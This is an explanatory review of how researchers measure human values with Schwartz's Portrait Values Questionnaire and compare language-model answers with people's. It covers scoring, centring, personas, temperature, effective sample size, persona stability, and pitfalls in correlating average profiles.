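# Do large language models reproduce human values? Comparing models with people on average and one by one

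## Human values, the questionnaires that measure them, and the two levels of comparison

Psychologists measure human values with questionnaires. Respondents rate goals or short descriptions of people, and their ratings indicate what they put first in life. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same questions, and researchers compare their answers with people's. Some researchers want to know which values a chatbot tends to express, while others hope to use generated answers alongside human ones or to try out a study before paying for it. Models often come close to the average human answer but are worse at reproducing how much people differ or what a particular person would say. To judge these comparisons, readers need to know what the questionnaire measures, how researchers score it and what human answers look like.

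### Schwartz's circle of values

The main theory in this research comes from Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He defines values as "transsituational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles", a definition that Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) repeat in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*. "Transsituational" means that the goal holds at work, at home and in the voting booth. "Varying in importance" matters just as much for measurement, because nearly everyone sees some worth in both safety and pleasure, but people differ in which one they will give up for the other.

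In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, Schwartz (2021) traces values to three requirements of human life: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with others, and the need of groups to survive. From these he derives ten values, which he arranges in a circle. The circle runs from self-direction (thinking and acting independently) to stimulation (excitement, novelty, challenge), hedonism (pleasure for oneself), achievement (success by social standards), power (control over people and resources) and security (safety and stability in one's own life and in society). Conformity (holding back impulses that would upset others or break rules) and tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion) come next and share a segment. They are followed by benevolence (care for the people one deals with often) and universalism (care for all people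 and for nature), which borders on self-direction.

Neighbouring values are compatible because a single act can serve both. Taking up rock climbing, for example, may satisfy both stimulation and hedonism. Values on opposite sides conflict, and Schwartz sums up these conflicts in two oppositions. The first is between openness to change (self-direction, stimulation and usually hedonism, which is also close to achievement) and conservation (security, conformity and tradition). The second is between self-enhancement (power and achievement) and self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism).

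Because the values form a circle, an attitude or habit that is strongly linked to one value should have steadily weaker links to the others in both directions around the circle. Religiosity, in Schwartz's example, goes most with tradition and least with hedonism. The boundaries between values are drawn for convenience, like those between colours on a colour wheel. Schwartz later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. He split power, for instance, into dominance over people and control of resources, and added humility and "face", the concern to protect one's public image.

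The evidence for preferring Schwartz's theory to its rivals is decent but limited. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, tested seven value measures on 271 psychology students at Cardiff. Four were too unreliable in this sample to include in the analysis. Of the remaining three, the questionnaire for Schwartz's 19 values best predicted what the students reported about their helpfulness, mental health and environmental behaviour.

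### The Portrait Values Questionnaire

In Schwartz's first instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, people rated abstract words such as "equality" or "wealth". Adolescents and people with less schooling found this hard, so he wrote the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which does not mention values. Each item is a short portrait of someone, matched to the respondent's gender, and the respondent judges how similar that person is to them. For example, "It is important to her to have a good time" measures hedonism, and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" measures conformity. Answers run from 1, "not like me at all", to 6, "very much like me". Options 1 and 2 express unlikeness and the other four express degrees of likeness, because most people endorse most values and the scale needs finer steps among the answers they choose.

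PVQ-40 has 40 portraits and scores the ten values with three to six items each. PVQ-21 is a shorter version for the European Social Survey, which regularly surveys random population samples in about thirty countries. The survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) justifies including it on the grounds that research on values had remained piecemeal because it lacked a theory-based instrument. PVQ-RR, the revised version, has 57 items and scores the 19 narrower values, which researchers can merge back into the original ten. It also drops the second sentence that the older portraits usually have, since a respondent may agree with one sentence and not the other. The figures for time and reliability below come from Schwartz's own comparison.

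| | PVQ-21 | PVQ-40 | PVQ-RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values scored | 10 | 10 | 19 (or 10) |
| Items per value | 2 (universalism 3) | 3 to 6 | 3 for each of the 19 |
| Minutes needed by 90% of respondents | 2–5 | 4–8 | 4–8 |
| Average reliability of the ten values | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Reliability here means Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when answers to the items meant for one value rise and fall together, so 0.57 is low. Averaging over a thousand people cancels most of the noise, so PVQ-21 works well for describing countries. It works less well for judging whether a model has matched one person's values, because that person's own score is uncertain. Researchers also disagree about how many values PVQ-21 can distinguish. Schwartz counts all ten as distinct in 79% of the samples he examined, whereas Schwartz and Cieciuch cite an earlier analysis in which only seven of the ten were distinct.

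The European survey codes its answers in the opposite direction, with 1 for "very much like me" and 6 for "not like me at all". If a researcher doesn't reverse them, power will appear to be the value Europeans consider most important.

### Scoring and centring

Mira, an invented respondent, fills in PVQ-40. She answers 5, 6, 5 and 6 on the four benevolence items, and 4, 3 and 5 on the three power items. Her raw score for each value is the average of her answers, which is 5.5 for benevolence and 4.0 for power. Her raw scores on all ten values make up her value profile.

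Read as it stands, the 4.0 suggests that power matters to Mira a fair amount, since 4 carries the label "moderately like me". But Mira gives high answers to almost everything, and her average over all 40 items is 4.8. Centring subtracts that average from each of her value scores:

benevolence: 5.5 − 4.8 = +0.7
power: 4.0 − 4.8 = −0.8

The centred score now shows that power is one of the things Mira cares about less. Suppose a second respondent, Tomas, gives lower ratings, with 4.5 for benevolence, 3.0 for power and an overall average of 3.8. His raw power score is one point below Mira's, but his centred scores are +0.7 for benevolence and −0.8 for power, the same as hers.

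Schwartz recommends centring because, he argues, people act on trade-offs between values. Whether someone takes a well-paid job that harms others depends on how they rank power against universalism, and hardly at all on how high their ratings are overall. Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, accept this argument for studies of the whole circle of values, but agree with critics that centring discards real information in a person's average rating. Centring also makes Mira's 40 answers sum to zero, so a high score on one value forces lower scores elsewhere. This creates some negative correlation between values whatever the respondents are like.

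Researchers centre model answers in the same way. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the average answer within each conversation before ranking a model's values. Without that step, a model that tends to answer 5 or 6 would look unlike people for a reason that has little to do with its priorities.

### What human answers look like

Most societies, on average, rank the ten values in a similar order. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations with schoolteachers from 56 and college students from 54, all using the older Schwartz Value Survey. Benevolence ranked first and power last in all three sets. Self-direction and universalism followed closely behind benevolence, and tradition and stimulation ranked just above power. The value ratings in 83% of the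 samples correlated at 0.80 or more with the shared pattern.

The exceptions are systematic. People in the black African samples rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little weight, as did students in Fiji and the Philippines. Groups that share an order of values can still differ in how much weight they give each one. The average profiles of teachers and students correlated at 0.93, but the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten values, with teachers giving more weight to security and tradition and students more to hedonism and stimulation.

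For PVQ-RR, the usual reference data set is that of Schwartz and Cieciuch, which covers 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, surveyed between 2017 and 2020 in 32 language versions. After centring, the median group average ranges from +0.79 for benevolence-caring (devotion to the welfare of people close to oneself) to −1.40 for power-dominance. Most of the groups are convenience samples of people whom local researchers could reach, often with many students, and the average age is 34. The data also failed a test of scalar invariance, which means that people with the same underlying priorities may answer differently depending on their country. Schwartz and Cieciuch therefore decline to publish national norms. In *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026) reviewed 233 publications and found partial invariance for PVQ-21, but they too caution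 against inferring differences between cultures from average levels. Researchers can rely on the broad order of values with some confidence, but much less on a gap of 0.2 between two countries.

The shared order of values describes averages. Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports both this order and substantial differences between individuals' priorities. Witte and colleagues measured these differences by deriving ten ideal profiles from the circle, one for each value. Someone who puts stimulation first, for example, should place hedonism and self-direction next, and tradition, conformity and security last. They compared these ideals with the centred profiles of 92,415 respondents in two rounds of the European Social Survey, and assigned each respondent to the best-fitting type if the correlation was at least 0.50. The share of people who fitted the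 universalism type was 32.0% in Finland in one round and as low as 2.0% in Lithuania. No type included as many as a third of the respondents in any country.

About 30% of the respondents fitted none of the ten types, ranging from 18.7% in Sweden to 54.0% in Israel. *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) cites the same work for the statement that up to 53% of individuals have no single dominant value, and builds simulated populations around that share. This is near the top of the national range (Hungary reached 53.0% in one round) and well above the figure for the whole sample. "No single dominant value" is also an imprecise description of people who fit no type. A person who ranks power first and universalism second has a clear favourite but may still fit no type, because the theory places those two values on opposite sides of the circle.

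### Language models as respondents

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. For a chatbot, they then train it further to give helpful replies. When the text so far is a questionnaire item, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, including the digits 1 to 6, and the software draws one of them. For example, the probabilities after a benevolence portrait might be 0.70 for "5", 0.20 for "4" and 0.10 for "6". The sampling temperature, T, is a setting that controls the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5 the chance of a "5" rises to about 0.91, and at 0, by convention, the software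 always takes the most likely digit. Changing the prompt, which is the text the user supplies, changes the probabilities before the temperature is applied, because the model is then continuing a different text.

A hundred runs of the same prompt are a hundred draws from one set of probabilities, so temperature alone does not make a model's answers resemble those of a sample of people. Rozen and colleagues ran each of their prompts 300 times, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and found that the plain questionnaire instructions did not produce answers like those of a human population. Researchers who want to simulate a population therefore vary the prompt by giving the model many personas, which are descriptions of the person it should answer as.

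This practice is called silicon sampling, and its best-known early example is *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues. They took background details of real participants in American surveys, wrote them up as short first-person backstories, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, continue each one with answers to political questions. They were looking for a property they named "algorithmic fidelity", the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model's output mirror those found in human groups. This is a stricter standard than matching one average, and much later work on simulated respondents starts from it. However, the concept doesn't specify which kind of resemblance a given study has shown.

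### Four questions that a comparison can answer

Aggregate-level comparisons use figures computed over a whole sample. Researchers can check whether the averages match, for example whether a model, over many runs, rates benevolence above power by about as much as people do. They can also check whether the values relate to one another as they do in people, so that a persona high on power tends to be low on universalism. Rozen and colleagues distinguish these as first-order and second-order statistics. Researchers can also check whether the generated answers vary as widely as human ones, which a correlation cannot show because it ignores the size of the differences. Individual-level comparisons test whether the answers generated for one person match that person's own, which requires data in which the real person behind each persona has filled in the questionnaire.

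Three invented people and three invented models show how much the answers can differ. Each cell gives a centred score for benevolence, then one for power.

| | Own answers | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +2.0, −2.0 | +2.0, 0.0 | +1.1, −1.1 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| Ben | +1.0, −1.0 | +1.0, −1.0 | +1.0, −1.0 | +1.0, −1.0 |
| Cho | 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0, −2.0 | +0.9, −0.9 | +2.0, −2.0 |

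All three models reproduce the human averages exactly, +1.0 for benevolence and −1.0 for power. Among the people, those who care more about benevolence care less about power (a correlation of −1), but in Model 1 the two values rise together (+1). Model 2 gets the averages and the relation right but shrinks the differences between people to a tenth of their true size. Model 3 matches the averages, the relation and the spread, so it would pass any aggregate test of these two values, even though it swaps Ana's and Cho's answers.

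A model that matched every person exactly would also pass the other tests. When the match is imperfect, success on a later one of the four questions does not always count for more than success on an earlier one. Model 2 matches Ben's score exactly and misses Ana's and Cho's by 0.9 points each, an average error of 0.6, and it keeps the three people in the right order. Model 3 matches the human spread exactly but has an average error of 1.3. A researcher who looked only at the size of the errors would choose Model 2, even though it almost erases the differences between people.

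## Giving a values questionnaire to a language model

### What counts as one respondent

When people complete 300 questionnaires, there are normally 300 respondents, but 300 questionnaires completed by a language model may represent one respondent, about twenty or 300, depending on what changed between runs. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes the unit of observation, which is one answer to one item in one session, from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing the researcher independently samples or varies. The experimental unit is the model in a comparison of many models and the prompt in a test of wording. By the same reasoning, it is the persona in a simulated population.

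Suppose a researcher gives one benevolence portrait to a model 300 times with the same prompt, and the probabilities are those of the earlier example: 0.70 for "5", 0.20 for "4" and 0.10 for "6". The expected answer is 4.9, with a standard deviation of 0.54. After 300 runs, the standard error of the average is about 0.03, but this describes only how precisely the researcher knows this model's average answer to this prompt. If a small change of wording would lower that average to 4.5, more runs with the old wording would not reveal it. The standard deviation of 0.54 also does not measure disagreement between people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that repeated runs may be independent draws from a model's output distribution, but warns that treating them as independent participants inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow.

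Asking each item in a fresh conversation under one fixed prompt also hides the relations between values. The model's answer to a benevolence item is then sampled independently of its answer to a power item, so over 300 runs the raw scores for the two values will correlate at about zero, whatever the model has learned about people. To find a value circle, the researcher has to vary the persona or something else in the prompt.

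Many studies have the equivalent of between one and 300 independent respondents. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) points to a formula from survey statistics, the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between answers within a cluster. Suppose 20 value prompts receive 15 runs each, and runs of the same prompt correlate at 0.9. The design effect is 1 + 0.9 × 14 = 13.6, so the 300 runs give about as much information as 22 independent respondents would. Rozen and colleagues used roughly this layout for their value prompts, with a list of about 20 value descriptions.

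Studies that treat each model as a respondent have the opposite problem, because they rarely include many models. Didenko and colleagues warn that with 11 to 20 models, a significance test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. Lin advises researchers with very few models to describe those models and not to generalise to others.

### Types of prompt

The example prompts below are invented, but they follow the forms that researchers use.

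| Prompt type | Example |
|---|---|
| No persona | "How much like you is this person?" |
| Demographic description | "Answer as a 52-year-old woman who works in nursing and enjoys gardening." |
| Name | "Answer as Mr. Garcia." |
| Model-written persona | "Answer as: Leila is a retired engineer who coaches a football team and worries about her savings." |
| Value prompt | "Answer as a person who cares about obeying all rules and laws." |
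| Backstory of a real person | "I am 34, I live in Ohio and I go to church most Sundays." |
| Earlier answers of a real person | "You rated your trust in strangers 3 out of 10. Now answer the next question." |

Rozen and colleagues compared the first five types. For the demographic descriptions, they drew age, gender, occupation and hobby at random from lists, so the descriptions varied but did not match the makeup of any actual population. For the names, they combined a title with a surname, with 60 names for each of five ethnic groups. For the model-written personas, they prompted each model to invent someone in two or three sentences, so the model also determined what sort of people the sample contained.

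The value prompts use wording from a different values questionnaire to avoid repeating the PVQ-RR items. Of the five prompt types, these brought the answers closest to the human value circle in most of the models, but they also supply part of what the questionnaire is meant to measure. The printed list needs checking before reuse because it swaps two of Schwartz's definitions, describing power-dominance as the power that money brings and power-resources as authority over others.

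Backstories and earlier answers come from real participants, so the researcher can compare the model's answers with each participant's own. A demographic description allows this comparison only if it describes someone who also filled in the questionnaire.

### Items, wording and the answer scale

People usually complete the PVQ in one sitting. Rozen and colleagues imitated this by putting all 57 items of the PVQ-RR into a single prompt. This takes only one request and lets the model take its earlier answers into account, which may make a profile more coherent or may just lead the model to repeat a pattern of digits. The alternative is to start a new conversation for each item, so that no answer can influence another and any consistency comes from the model and the persona. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff,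 2026) used this method to give personality items to 56 models. Rozen and colleagues also asked two Llama models the items in sequence. Neither this method nor the single prompt came consistently closer to human data.

If a model answers several items in the same conversation, their order may affect its answers. *CAPE* (2025) tested a personality questionnaire with the items in random order, grouped by trait, or rotating through the traits. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo stayed stable, while those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, especially when items were grouped by trait. All four models are now old, so these results may not hold for current ones.

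The standard PVQ has separate male and female versions. *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024) matched the version to the persona's gender and used each version for half of the runs when there was no persona. Rozen and colleagues also used each version for half of their runs, so their non-binary personas got portraits of either a man or a woman. The European Social Survey has since adopted a single version about "this person". This neutral wording avoids a mismatch between persona and portrait, but a researcher who uses it should compare the model with people who read the same wording.

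In the original questionnaire, every point on the answer scale has a label. Rozen and colleagues labeled only the two ends, 1 and 6, in their prompts. A model given only these labels is not told that 3 already means "a little like me", and may treat the middle of the scale as neutral. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) instead lists all six labels and presents them in both orders, from "very much like me" down and from "not like me at all" up.

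Presenting both directions matters because models favour some options whatever the question. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment on multiple-choice questions with evenly distributed correct answers, in which LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. The bias was tied more to the letter than to its position. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had open models choose between two answers, presented in both orders. Order changed the choices in all 18 model configurations that had enough data to test. Ten leaned towards option A and eight away from it, so no single correction would work for every model.

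Rating scales have a similar problem. Meyer and colleagues used pairs of opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". In a sample of 20,993 people, those who agreed more with one kind of statement tended to agree less with the other, and the average ratings for the two kinds correlated between −0.69 and −0.82, depending on the trait. Across the 56 models, the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, meaning that models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with its opposite. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to this response bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. The bias was weaker in the proprietary models but still present.

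The PVQ has no reversed portraits, so researchers cannot run the same test on it. Centring removes a constant upward or downward bias, but not a preference for a particular answer. Suppose a model would rate benevolence 6 and power 2, but gives "5" half the time regardless of the portrait. Its averages become 5.5 and 3.5, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2, with or without centring.

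### Temperature, repeats and missing answers

At a temperature of 0 a researcher needs only one run of each prompt, which is why Chetvergov and colleagues could send nearly a million requests to 35 configurations. But a small difference in probability can then change the answer by a whole point on the scale. If a model gives "5" a probability of 0.51 and "4" a probability of 0.49, it answers "5" at temperature 0. If a trivial rewording reverses the two probabilities, it answers "4". At temperature 1 the same rewording lowers the average answer only from 4.51 to 4.49. Didenko and colleagues cite this general objection from the statistician Evan Miller, who argues that a lower temperature may just shift variation from the answers drawn for each prompt to the prompts' averages.

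Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output either. Didenko and colleagues mention a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large open model at this setting gave 80 different completions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that answers "swing" when the same question is repeated, and treats a model's values as a distribution. If the software gives the probabilities of the six answers, the researcher can calculate the average from them without repeating the question.

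Otherwise, it is usually better to use the available runs for different wordings and label orders than for many repeats. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from 1 repeat to 20 raised the generalisability coefficient, which measures reliability across conditions on a scale from 0 to 1, only from 0.347 to 0.365. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested wording on PVQ-40 with five versions of the instructions, written by five different models. The standard deviation across versions averaged 9.3% of the mean score, compared with 2.5% or less on three other value tasks. For a value with a mean of 4.0, that is about 0.37 points, nearly twice the 0.2-point gap between two countries that is already hard to interpret. Centring may remove some of this variation if a wording raises or lowers all the ratings together.

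Some replies contain no usable answer. In Rozen and colleagues' study, Gemma 2 27B produced unreadable output for the demographic prompt at temperature 0, and they reported no result for that condition. Researchers can avoid this by taking the most probable of the permitted answers, as Kovač and colleagues did with the letters A to F. They then always get an answer, but cannot tell when the model would have refused.

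Chetvergov and colleagues were stricter. They left every unreadable reply as missing and reported an effect only where at least 80% of the data in each of their four sets of situations were valid. In their test of whether ratings predict choices, 18 of the 35 configurations had no usable data. Filling such gaps with the midpoint of the scale would be worse than leaving them, because it would record moderate opinions that the model never gave. It could also distort comparisons if most of a model's refusals involve certain personas or values.

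### Stability after unrelated conversations

A person's values should not change with the topic of conversation. Kovač and colleagues tested whether this holds for 21 models from the LLaMA-2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families. They told each model to play one of 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction or one of 50 well-known real people. A second copy of the model played a human user and opened a conversation about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three messages, the researchers inserted a PVQ-40 item. They tested each of the 40 items separately so that no answer could affect another. With five topics and five repetitions, the 60 fictional characters required 60,000 answers per model.

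They measured two kinds of stability. Rank-order stability measures how well personas keep their order on one value when the conversation topic changes, for example whether Gandalf scores higher than Gollum on benevolence both after the chess conversation and after the joke. Ipsative stability measures how well the values within one profile keep their order, for example whether benevolence stays above tradition. Both are correlations between pairs of topics, averaged over all pairs, and 1 means no change in order. The human figures below come from studies that followed the same people for years.

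| Respondents | Rank-order stability | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| People from age 10 to 12 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| People from age 20 to 28 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

In the model rows, the first column is for fictional characters and the second is for models without a persona. With real people as personas, Mixtral's rank-order stability rose to 0.50 and Qwen's to 0.46, still below the human figures. The comparison favours the models, since a few messages about chess should change values less than eight years of early adulthood. A low score is therefore evidence that a model's values are less stable than a person's, but Mixtral's 0.84 does not show that its values are equally stable.

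Longer conversations made the personas harder to tell apart. For Mixtral, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 43, while ipsative stability held steady. Kovač and colleagues found that the characters' profiles moved towards the one the model gives without a persona. Each character still had a clear order of values, but these orders became more alike, which a researcher who looked only at ipsative stability would miss.

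These models are now several generations old. The same research group, Flowers Team, ranks newer ones on its *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, where Llama 3.3 70B, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B all have a rank-order stability of about 0.81. Some large or recent models score lower, including Qwen3-235B (0.68), Llama 4 Scout (0.50) and phi-4 (0.10). The leaderboard's test uses new personas, longer contexts and a different topic for each persona, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of 2024. But an easier test does not explain the improvement, because Mixtral scores only 0.28 on the new one.

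Tests from 2026 suggest that personas are now more stable between separate conversations than within a long one, though the tests did not use the PVQ. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) reports very stable symptom scores between conversations, but over nine exchanges of neutral dialogue the scores drifted upwards for four of the five models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the average self-report score of a default persona moved by 0.2 points between turns 6 and 18 for GPT 5.1, but rose by 3.2 points, from 12.4 to 15.6, for Gemini.

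*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) found value drift in only 1.9% of GPT-4o's personas and 6.4% of Gemma-4-E4B's, by its strict criterion. That criterion compares each persona's first two conversations with its whole history, including those two. A persona that departed from its assigned values at the start and then didn't change would therefore count as stable.

Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models on short dilemmas about cultural values. The ranking of the models held across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. This supports comparing models with one another under identical conditions, but gives less support to comparing a model's score with a human average, because that comparison depends on the absolute score.

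### A protocol for PVQ-40

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) advises psychologists not to use models as participants, but its advice on varying prompts and keeping records applies to anyone who does. The steps below are for a study of one model with 100 personas.

1. Write down the claim and the unit of analysis before collecting data. Here each persona is one respondent. Without personas, the model would be the only respondent.
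2. Take the questionnaire from Schwartz's repository, in an authorised translation if the study is not in English. These translations typically went through three or more rounds of back-translation and comment, which a model's own translation would bypass. Match the male or female version to the persona.
3. Write three wordings of the instructions and combine each with both orders of the six answer labels, which gives six versions. Print all the labels and ask for one label only.
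4. Test the prompts on a few extra personas. Fix the rules for reading answers and for retrying failed requests, and then leave them alone.
5. Give every item in a fresh conversation, at temperature 1, once per version. This takes 100 × 40 × 6 = 24,000 requests. Repeat a subset after an unrelated conversation to see whether the profiles hold.
6. Save each full reply before coding it from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Record refusals and unreadable replies separately, and treat both as missing.
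7. Score and centre each completed questionnaire separately. The open code in *R/pvq40.R* centres the scores by default.
8. To compare averages, combine the six versions within each persona and calculate the uncertainty across personas. To compare spread, use one version at a time, since people answer each item once and averaging six answers would remove noise that remains in the human data. Report how far the results differ between versions.

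Researchers should publish the exact model version, the provider, the dates, the temperature and other settings, and every prompt word for word, including those they abandoned. The dates are needed because, as Lin notes, providers update models without notice under the same name. Researchers should also publish the share of invalid answers for each item, persona and version, along with the scoring code, the full replies and the raw item answers. Raw answers let others check the scoring when its description is unclear. For example, Kovač and colleagues describe a scale with six options but a coding that runs from 1 to 5.

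## Comparing average value profiles and judging a high correlation

After scoring and centring the answers, most researchers average them into one profile for the model and one for people, then correlate the two. The correlation is often high. Rozen and colleagues, for example, found rank correlations above 0.8 for many of their prompts. How much a high correlation shows depends on which differences the measure ignores and how well a second human sample, a single person or a crude guess would have scored.

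### Level, spread and shape

Two value profiles can differ in level, spread or shape. Level is the respondent's average answer over the whole questionnaire. Spread is how far the respondent's separate value scores lie from that average. Shape is the order of the values and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, take this division from a 1953 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser. Centring removes level, as it did for Mira and Tomas.

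The Pearson correlation ignores both level and spread. For two centred profiles x and y it is

r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²),

where each sum runs over all the values. It equals 1 whenever one profile is a stretched or shrunken copy of the other. The Spearman correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it also ignores how large the gaps between values are. The mean absolute difference is the average number of points by which the two profiles disagree, regardless of direction. On centred scores it reflects spread and shape, and on raw scores it reflects level as well.

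The profiles below are invented, though the human column follows the usual order fairly closely. Model A's scores are double the human scores. Model B's scores are the same for nine values and one point lower for power.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | +0.7 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| Universalism | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Self-direction | +0.5 | +1.0 | +0.1 |
| Security | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
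| Conformity | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Hedonism | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Achievement | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Tradition | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Stimulation | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Power | −1.1 | −2.2 | −0.9 |
| *Pearson correlation with people* | | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| *Spearman correlation with people* | | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| *Mean absolute difference from people* | | 0.38 | 0.30 |

Model A has a perfect correlation but is off by 0.38 points on average. It puts benevolence 3.6 points above power, while the human gap is 1.8. Model B gives nine of the ten values the same score but still has a Pearson correlation of 0.73, because people rate power far below everything else. Power accounts for 1.21 of the 2.54 in the sum of squared human scores, so any model that puts it well below the rest will get a fairly high correlation. Model B is also closer to people in points than Model A is, so the two kinds of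 measure rank the models in opposite orders.

Pearson and Spearman correlations can also differ. Suppose a model copies the human profile but swaps power and stimulation, which are 0.6 points apart. The Pearson correlation drops to 0.86. If it instead swaps achievement and tradition, which are only 0.1 apart, the Pearson correlation stays at almost exactly 1. The Spearman correlation is 0.99 in both cases, because each swap moves two values by one rank. Where several values lie close together, as in the middle of the human order, differences too small to matter can also lower the Spearman correlation.

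A comparison should therefore give at least one correlation, the mean absolute difference, and the ratio of the standard deviation of the model's value scores to that of the human scores. For Model A this ratio is 2.0, which means the model exaggerates the differences between values, spreading its scores twice as widely as people do on average.

### Average profiles from 2024 to 2026

*AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from an older generation, built on or related to a language model called BERT. For each PVQ-RR portrait, the models estimated how well each answer label followed from the text, rather than writing an answer, and the researchers calculated scores from these probabilities. Most of the models scored low on most values. Two, multilingualDeBERTa and to some extent BART, hardly distinguished between the ten values. DistilRoBERTa scored relatively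 low on everything except hedonism, stimulation and, to a degree, benevolence.

Low scores on every value are a difference in level, which centring would remove, while a correlation would miss the lack of distinction between values because that is a difference in spread. Pellert and colleagues compared the models' scores with a human profile for moral norms but not for values. Their study shows that researchers can extract a value profile from such models, but it does not measure how human that profile is.

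For *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues gave Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the whole PVQ-RR ten times each in August 2023. They compared the models' average scores with Schwartz and Cieciuch's data from 49 cultural groups. All four models scored higher than people on universalism and lower on achievement, power and face. Every model except GPT-3.5 scored higher on self-direction, and three of the four scored lower on security. On benevolence and conformity, some models scored higher than people and others lower.

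Hadar-Shoval and colleagues describe this as a substantial divergence from human values. Much of the apparent conflict with the high correlations that others report disappears when spread and shape are considered separately. People rank universalism and self-direction near the top and power at the bottom. A model that raises the first two and lowers the third stretches the human profile, as Model A does, so its correlation with people can stay high. Lowering security, however, changes the shape of the profile, because people rank it in the middle.

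The study's results should be read with caution for two reasons. First, the prompt told each model that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality style, and asked how well each portrait reflected what those creators wanted. A model could answer by describing a company's intentions. Second, the researchers reported the differences as *t* values, which divide the gap between the model and human averages by the uncertainty of the model's average over ten runs. A gap of 0.1 points gives a *t* of about 3.2 if the standard deviation across runs is 0.1, which passes their threshold of 2.53, but a gap of 0.5 points gives only 2.0 if the standard deviation is 0.8. The deepest colours in their chart may therefore mark the model whose answers varied least between runs, although a reader would assume they mark the largest differences from people.

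A year later, Segerer (2025), in *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave PVQ-40 to Gemini 2.0, ChatGPT 4o and DeepSeek R1 to see whether a Chinese model would differ from two American ones. All three rated benevolence and universalism highly. For Gemini and ChatGPT, the odds of a higher rating were about 3.5 times as high for these items as for openness items. DeepSeek put less weight on power and achievement than the others did, but the size of the difference is very uncertain, with an interval running from almost no effect to an enormous one. Segerer had predicted that DeepSeek would also put extra weight on benevolence and universalism, because Chinese culture leans collectivist, but it did not.

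DeepSeek's explanations suggest that culture had little to do with its answers on achievement. It justified a low rating by saying that, as an AI, it had no personal goals and no wish to impress anyone. Gemini read the same kind of item as being about doing its job well, and chose "a little like me". Segerer allows for this explanation. If it is right, the two models interpreted the question differently, and their achievement scores do not measure the same thing. ChatGPT gave the highest ratings on all four groups of values, but centring would have removed this difference in level. The study had no human sample, so it can rank the three models against one another but cannot show which is most like people.

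Work from 2026 covers many more models. *Knowing But Not Doing* reports a correlation of 0.91 between the average PVQ-40 profiles of ten models and 47 Americans, along with differences in magnitude. Chetvergov and colleagues give average PVQ-40 scores for 14 configurations of open models: +0.84 for self-direction, +0.81 for universalism and −1.64 for power. Among people, even power-dominance, the lowest of the 19 narrower values, has a median of −1.40. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires differ, but like the 2023 results, it suggests that models rank power last, as people do, and score it lower than people do.

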